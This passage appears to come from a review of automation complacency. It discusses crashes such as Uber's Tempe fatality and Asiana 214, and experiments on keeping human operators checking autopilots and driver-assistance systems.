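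On March 18, 2018, a test car that Uber had equipped to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had travelled the same route in automated mode more than 70 times. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly.

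This case is a better fit than Mountain View for the idea that uneventful repetition reduces checking. The operator knew the road, and the car had presumably driven it many times without hitting anyone, but those trips were poor evidence of how it would handle a pedestrian crossing in the dark away from a crossing point. Uber's staffing and supervision also had an influence. The company had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and the NTSB criticised it for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. A second person might have watched the road or noticed that the operator wasn't watching it.

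Asiana Airlines flight 214 involved the opposite combination of experience. The Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco in July 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died. The captain at the controls had more than 9,600 flight hours but only about 33 on the 777, which he was learning to fly. During the approach he switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In the active mode, this stopped the automatic throttle from controlling the airspeed. He believed the automatic throttle would still keep the aircraft fast enough, and the speed fell more than 30 knots below the target before the crew reacted.

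According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the crew monitored the airspeed inadequately. The pilot had flown too few hours on the 777 for long exposure to a faultless system to explain this. He seems to have expected its automatic throttle to work like those on other aircraft, so his task expertise did not protect him and may have misled him. But the instructor beside him had more than 3,000 hours on the type and also failed to act in time. The NTSB found that fatigue and a heavy workload contributed. The mode display showed that the throttle was no longer holding the speed, but as in the 747 experiment, the pilots did not take this in.

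### What crash records leave out

More recent US investigations cover many more crashes but include less about each driver. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a review of 956 reported crashes involving Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. This is good evidence that drivers were not supervising adequately in those crashes, but it doesn't show how long they had been using Autopilot.

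In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, including driving through red lights. Several of the reported violations occurred at one junction in Maryland. As at Mountain View, an error that depends on the place could seem random to a visitor. Local drivers who were watching would have the best chance of discovering it and could learn to predict it.

Accident reports can also make experience look more dangerous than it is. Suppose commuters each make 500 trips in their first year with an automated system, 20 of them in the first fortnight, and the risk of a crash is the same on every trip. About 96% of their crashes that year would then happen after the first fortnight. Investigators who find that most drivers in crashes were used to their cars can therefore conclude very little about the effect of experience unless they also know how many safe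 trips new and experienced drivers made.

Accident files also overstate how common inattention is. If drivers are badly distracted on one trip in ten, and distraction makes a crash ten times as likely, distracted drivers will account for just over half of the crashes. Nobody investigates trips that end without a crash. To establish how the Tempe operator's 70-odd earlier runs affected their checking, researchers would mostly need to know where the operator looked during those runs, such as on the fifth, thirtieth and sixtieth.

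## Experiments that try to keep operators checking

Operators have less reason to check an autopilot with each hour it runs without a fault, so researchers have tested ways to keep them checking. Different experiments have varied the automation's reliability, planted failures in training, displayed the system's uncertainty, changed what people learn before they start, given part of the work back to the operator or guided where operators look. Most of these experiments measured detected failures, glances or reaction times, not whether people felt a need to retest the automation. The results are therefore better evidence that a method changes checking than that it does so by creating doubt.

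### Varying the reliability

The psychologist Ellen Langer argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and that the view becomes harder to change each time they encounter the device in the same way. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reasoned in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* that people would not form such a view of automation if its reliability kept changing.

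Twenty-four adults did a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level and supervised automation that monitored four meters. In every 10-minute block, a pointer on one of the meters moved out of place 16 times. The automation corrected most of these malfunctions. When it failed to correct one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

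In one group, the automation's reliability was constant. For half of these people, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block, and for the other half it caught 9. In the other group, reliability alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. Both groups therefore had the same average number of failures to find.

The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first of the 12 blocks. In every later block, the group whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures than the constant-reliability group, and its advantage grew over the four half-hour sessions. After the fourth block, the variable-reliability group caught more than 80% of the failures, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. Someone glancing at the meters at regular intervals would have to look about every 12 seconds to catch 80% of faults that last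 10 seconds, so the variable-reliability group was probably checking them often.

For the last 20 minutes, the automation detected no malfunctions. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did worse than the other group, although both had detected malfunctions equally well when working by hand. People who have stopped checking a system may not fully resume even when it fails every time.

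The level of reliability seemed to matter less than changes in it. Within the constant group, the share of failures people detected did not differ significantly between those who had seven to find in every block and those who had two. According to the interval formula, the people with seven should have looked nearly twice as often. But these subgroups were small, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

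In a journal article the following year, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Varying the reliability seems to help only when operators have other tasks to do at the same time.

These results don't justify making an autopilot less reliable on purpose. Automation that alternates between the two reliability levels catches about 72% of malfunctions on average. If the operator catches 80% of the rest, the two together catch 94%. With automation that always catches 87.5%, the operator needs to catch only 55% of the rest to do as well, and automation that catches 99% does better even if nobody is checking it. The exception is a total breakdown of the automation, when only the operator can catch malfunctions and may have stopped checking. Parasuraman and colleagues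 suggest that complacency could do serious harm then, even if the automation had been almost perfect before.

### Planting failures in training

Trainers can let people experience failures without making the working system worse. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this with 24 engineering students, using the simulated spacecraft and diagnostic aid described earlier. They later excluded one student.

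The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten faults in training. These students had to write down every fault they found, and the experimenter then told them what they had missed.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when everything appeared normal, students who had experienced the silent failures opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for those who had only heard the warning. The gap showed no sign of narrowing over the nine faults. These counts are an unusually direct measure of unprompted checking.

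The aid gave no alarm for the tenth fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training (apparently 8 of 10 students against 2 of 11). When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the special training. The training mainly helped students catch the first failure, which may be the only one that matters for a driver.

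The silent failures did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the diagnoses, and 74% of the students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who were deliberately given wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the alarm was quiet.

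Participants therefore doubted only the function that had failed. A driver who practises with faulty steering may go on trusting the brakes, so a trainer would need to deliberately introduce a failure in each important function. This may not hold for other systems, since Muir and Moray found that distrust did spread between functions.

These results also qualify Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This bias includes missing problems that the automation misses and following its wrong advice. Instructions alone did fail with most of Bahner and colleagues' students. But planted silent failures sharply reduced the number of missed problems, and in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, an early wrong diagnosis reduced how often participants followed wrong advice.

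### Displaying the system's uncertainty

A system that can estimate how well it is performing could display that estimate to show operators when checking is most worthwhile. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes two early attempts in cars. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a schematic face that looked uncertain in unclear situations, and those drivers kept a larger safety margin before a possible collision. Helldin and colleagues (2013) displayed the estimate as a row of seven bars. Drivers who saw the bars spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things than drivers who didn't, but they took over control faster.

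Kunze and colleagues' display was an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 beats a minute on a clear road to 140 in thick fog. In a simulator, 34 people spent 20 minutes in a car with conditional automation while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Only some of them had the heartbeat display. The drive ended with a takeover request in thick fog, seven seconds before the car would otherwise have hit a stopped vehicle.

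When the fog appeared, drivers with the heartbeat increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by 22 percentage points. The other drivers' attention did not change significantly. At their closest, drivers with the heartbeat were 2.8 seconds from a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others. The drivers with the heartbeat did not take control significantly sooner, so they probably did better because they already knew what the surrounding traffic was doing.

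Without the heartbeat display, drivers' trust ratings did not follow the visibility, even though anyone who looked up could see the fog and the researchers had told everyone that such systems can fail. These drivers seem not to have connected the weather with the automation's reliability, whereas the display made that connection for the drivers who had it.

Drivers might, however, watch the display and stop checking for themselves, and the experiments partly support this worry. Kunze and colleagues' drivers spent 12% of the period before the takeover request looking at the heartbeat. Even on a clear road they glanced at it often and completed fewer searches than the other group. In the fog, though, they looked at the road more. Helldin and colleagues' drivers fit the worry better, because they seem to have relied on the bars to show them when they needed to look.

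In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, the heartbeat followed the visibility exactly and was fastest when the car needed help. Real estimates will sometimes be wrong, so a harder test would be a system failure while the display shows low uncertainty. An uncertainty display might have revealed the software's changing classifications before the Tempe crash. But if a car never detects an obstacle, the display won't show any uncertainty about it, and a driver who waits for a faster heartbeat will react too late.

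Longer use may also weaken the effect. Kunze and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. They doubt that drivers would keep making the effort to monitor it if the car drove safely. Kunze (2017), in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience*, had proposed less obtrusive signals that would not require regular glances at the instrument cluster. A later simulator study gave drivers separate signals for separate functions. The signals helped less experienced drivers most at takeovers, and interviews suggested that extra workload was a major obstacle to the benefits.

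In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) studied repeated exposure by showing 50 people a morning and an evening video of a drive through the German city of Ulm each day for three days. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that the software had recognised, and icons predicted whether each pedestrian would cross. The researchers used real image-recognition software, so viewers also saw its mistakes.

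Trust still rose, from 3.4 out of 5 on the first day to 3.9 on the third. Perhaps viewers learned that the mistakes did no harm, since the videos came from ordinary drives and the car never acted on a wrong label. The experiment had no comparison group without overlays, so it can't show whether the overlays slowed or sped up the rise in trust. The viewers also had no way to intervene, and Jansen and colleagues did not measure checking.

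Their review cites a 2022 study in which Woide and colleagues found that a picture of the vehicles a car has detected builds trust only if people can compare it with what they see, and that showing vehicles that don't exist undermines trust. Such a picture could encourage checks because it lets a driver notice a fault, for example when a cyclist ahead is missing from the screen. A heartbeat or a row of bars gives the driver nothing to compare with the road.

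### Teaching capabilities and limits

A short briefing costs much less than a new display. In a 2026 experiment in Japan, 55 people who had never used partial automation heard one of three explanations before a 15-minute motorway drive in a simulator. The basic explanation was only that the car steered and controlled its speed, and that the driver had to monitor the road and take over after an alert. The explanation of capabilities covered how the cameras detect other vehicles and why poor images make the system less accurate. The explanation of limits emphasized the conditions in which the system might work poorly and the driver's duty to step in.

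At the end of the drive, the car ahead braked too hard for the automation to cope, and the system asked the driver to take over. The median reaction time was 2.1 seconds after the capability briefing, 2.8 seconds after the briefing on limits and 2.7 seconds after the basic one. Only the difference between the capability and limits groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that explaining capabilities works better than the basic briefing.

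The two longer briefings both mentioned bad weather and late alerts, so the experiment compared an explanation of how the system works with a list of conditions, more than it compared positive information with negative. Drivers who understood the cameras may have found the car's displays more meaningful. They looked at the displays for longer, but the researchers analysed gaze only for 24 seconds around one moment when another car cut in. The takeover also came at an announced limit, so the reaction times don't show who would notice a failure that came without a warning.

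Trust grew about equally in all three groups, so a few minutes of smooth driving affected trust more than what people had just heard. The warnings may have had little effect because the weather stayed clear and drivers met few of the conditions the warnings described. Accurate warnings did make drivers more careful in Beggiato's simulator experiment, where drivers encountered the problems described. Specific warnings seem to help people check at the right moment, but they give people little reason to check at other times.

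### Handing back part of the work

Operators can also do the automated task by hand from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people supervise automated engine monitoring for three half-hour sessions while they tracked a target and managed fuel. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group did the engine monitoring by hand for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had detected too few failures did. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

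All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did 10 minutes of manual work detected significantly more in the remaining 40 minutes with automation.

The participants may have improved because they had just practised finding the same engine faults that the automation sometimes missed. Flying or driving by hand doesn't give equivalent practice, since a driver who steers for 10 minutes isn't practising noticing when automatic steering goes wrong. If the manual period instead interrupted a habit of not checking, steering by hand might help too, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

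Returning the task only to people who need it spares those who are already checking well. In the laboratory, the researchers could identify who needed it by counting missed failures. Real autopilots fail too rarely for this, so cars would need another measure, such as the driver's glances, which has its own weaknesses.

Frequent changes of control don't guarantee close supervision either. In another experiment reported by Parasuraman and colleagues, people alternated between manual and automated work in 10-minute blocks. They later reported only 50% of the small deviations in automated tracking, 40% of those in automated monitoring and 25% of those in automated fuel management. The researchers did not ask about deviations after every block, so that people would not hunt for them. The researchers found no lasting loss of performance when people went back to manual control.

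Shared steering lets the driver steer a little without switching the automation off. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position within its lane. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop steering when the driver does this.

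Alexandra Mueller of IIHS surveyed 1,260 regular users of these systems and showed them videos of motorway situations. In one, the car was about to pass a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of systems with shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the truck had been weaving. On a clear road, the two groups differed little.

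Mueller suggests that drivers hesitate to touch the wheel if they will have to reactivate the system afterwards. In terms of the checking theory, this design makes checking take more effort. Most owners thought their system allowed shared steering whether it did or not, so they may have picked up the habit without consciously understanding the rule. But they were predicting their own behaviour, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers. Drivers who steer away from a truck are also guarding against the truck, and not necessarily testing the automation. A hand on the wheel may still help a driver notice a fault, as a hand on the control column seemed to help the Dutch pilots notice ice.

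### Directing a pilot's attention

Smith and Schnell tried to help fighter pilots divide their attention without making them more doubtful. During live combat manoeuvres, an autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft while the pilot worked on other combat tasks. The researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust, with and without a system designed to calibrate the pilot's attention.

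With the system running, pilots performed better overall on their tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the agent more, although induced uncertainty should lower trust. The system may have let pilots check less often but at better moments, which would be an improvement. But pilots who neglected the agent might also get more of their other work done, so a convincing test would have to include failures for them to find. Pilots might also start to look only when prompted, as some Tesla drivers seemed to do with attention reminders.

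### How long the effects last

Only some of these methods have had a test over several sessions, and not all of those tests measured checking.

| Method | Length of test | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable reliability | Four 30-minute sessions | Failures detected | Advantage grew over the sessions |
| Temporary manual control | Three 30-minute sessions | Failures detected | Better detection in the remaining 40 minutes |
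| Display of sensor health (Nottingham) | Five daily drives | Readiness in an emergency | Drivers with the display were ready sooner on day four |
| Overlays with visible mistakes | Six videos over three days | Trust | Trust rose |
| Silent failures in training | 100 minutes on the day of training | Readings opened and faults missed | More checks; far fewer missed the first silent failure |
| Heartbeat display | One 20-minute drive | Glances and takeover | More looks at the road in fog |
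| Short briefing | One 15-minute drive | Reaction time | Faster after capabilities than after limits |

The best evidence of lasting effects on detection comes from two laboratory tasks from the 1990s, each lasting no more than two hours in total. None of these experiments retested people after several weeks. If the effect of a planted failure fades with further fault-free use, as the learning theory predicts, training would need to be repeated, but these experiments don't show how often.

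### False alarms, workload and disuse

People can stop heeding signals of uncertainty if nothing usually follows them. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, identifies false alarms as a common reason why people stop using automation. Designers often forget how rare the problem is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. Suppose a car gets into difficulty on one drive in 1,000, and a warning sounds on 95% of those drives and on 2% of the others. Only about one warning in 22 will be real.

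A warning can be correct even when no trouble follows. If a display indicates a 10% chance of trouble, there should be no trouble nine times out of ten. But a driver may still learn to ignore such warnings. Designers can reduce this problem by asking for a quick check, such as a look at the road, when the risk is slight, and reserving loud alarms for cases where the driver must act.

More uncertainty can also make checking harder. In a 40-minute simulated drive with partial automation, researchers varied how unpredictable hazard locations were and how often events occurred. Drivers detected hazards less well when these demands were higher, and their performance declined over time. They also reported high workload and stress. Kunze and colleagues' drivers also reported more effort with the heartbeat, and particularly disliked having to keep watching it. A method that makes people want to check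 more may therefore leave them less able to keep checking.

Some operators will respond to doubt by switching the system off, as several of the Tesla drivers did after it surprised them. This is sensible if the automation performs worse than they do, but if it performs better, they lose a useful system and learn nothing more about it.

Making operators more doubtful by the same amount can help one and hurt another. In the worked example on checking intervals, the best plan was to check every 10 minutes, for a total loss of 12 units an hour. Operators who are led to believe that failures are four times as common halve their checking interval. Someone who had been checking every 40 minutes then checks every 20, which cuts the loss from 25.5 units to 15. Someone who had been checking every 10 minutes then checks every 5, which raises the loss from 12 to 15. Methods that respond to the individual,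 such as returning the task only to people who are missing failures, avoid some of this unnecessary checking.

### Honest signals and manufactured doubt

An honest signal gives the operator true information about something uncertain. A lower confidence reading in fog is honest if the sensors work less well there. Training with staged faults is also honest if the trainees know that instructors may stage faults and don't conclude that the real system fails as often as it does in training.

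Deliberately creating doubt makes a system seem less reliable than it is. The unexplained amber periods on the Nottingham sensor display did no harm in an experiment, but in a car on sale, an amber light without a sensor problem would mislead drivers about the car. Making the car swerve slightly on purpose on a public road would be worse, because it would also expose people outside the car to a risk they had not accepted.

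If people can't stay attentive to a machine that almost never fails, there is a serious case for giving them a few false prompts. These might prevent a death, and most drivers might approve of them if asked. But operators judge how much to trust a system by what it has done, and false faults mislead them about that. A driver who discovers the deception may also dismiss the next real warning. Someone frightened into driving by hand could be in more danger if the automation drove more safely.

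Part of the objection would no longer apply if pilots or drivers agreed in advance that some prompts would be tests, without knowing which, and were told immediately after each test. They would then have a reason to respond to every prompt and could leave out the tests when judging how reliable the system is. The tests should change only what the operator sees or hears, not how the vehicle moves. They would still take time and attention, and people might learn to recognise them, as drivers learned the timing of attention reminders.

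Software updates create real uncertainty about how a system will behave, so manufacturers could use them to encourage retesting without having to invent a reason for it. A notice could name the changed functions and suggest trying them first on a familiar road with plenty of room. Some Tesla owners already do this on their own, but none of these experiments tested whether a notice would persuade other drivers to.
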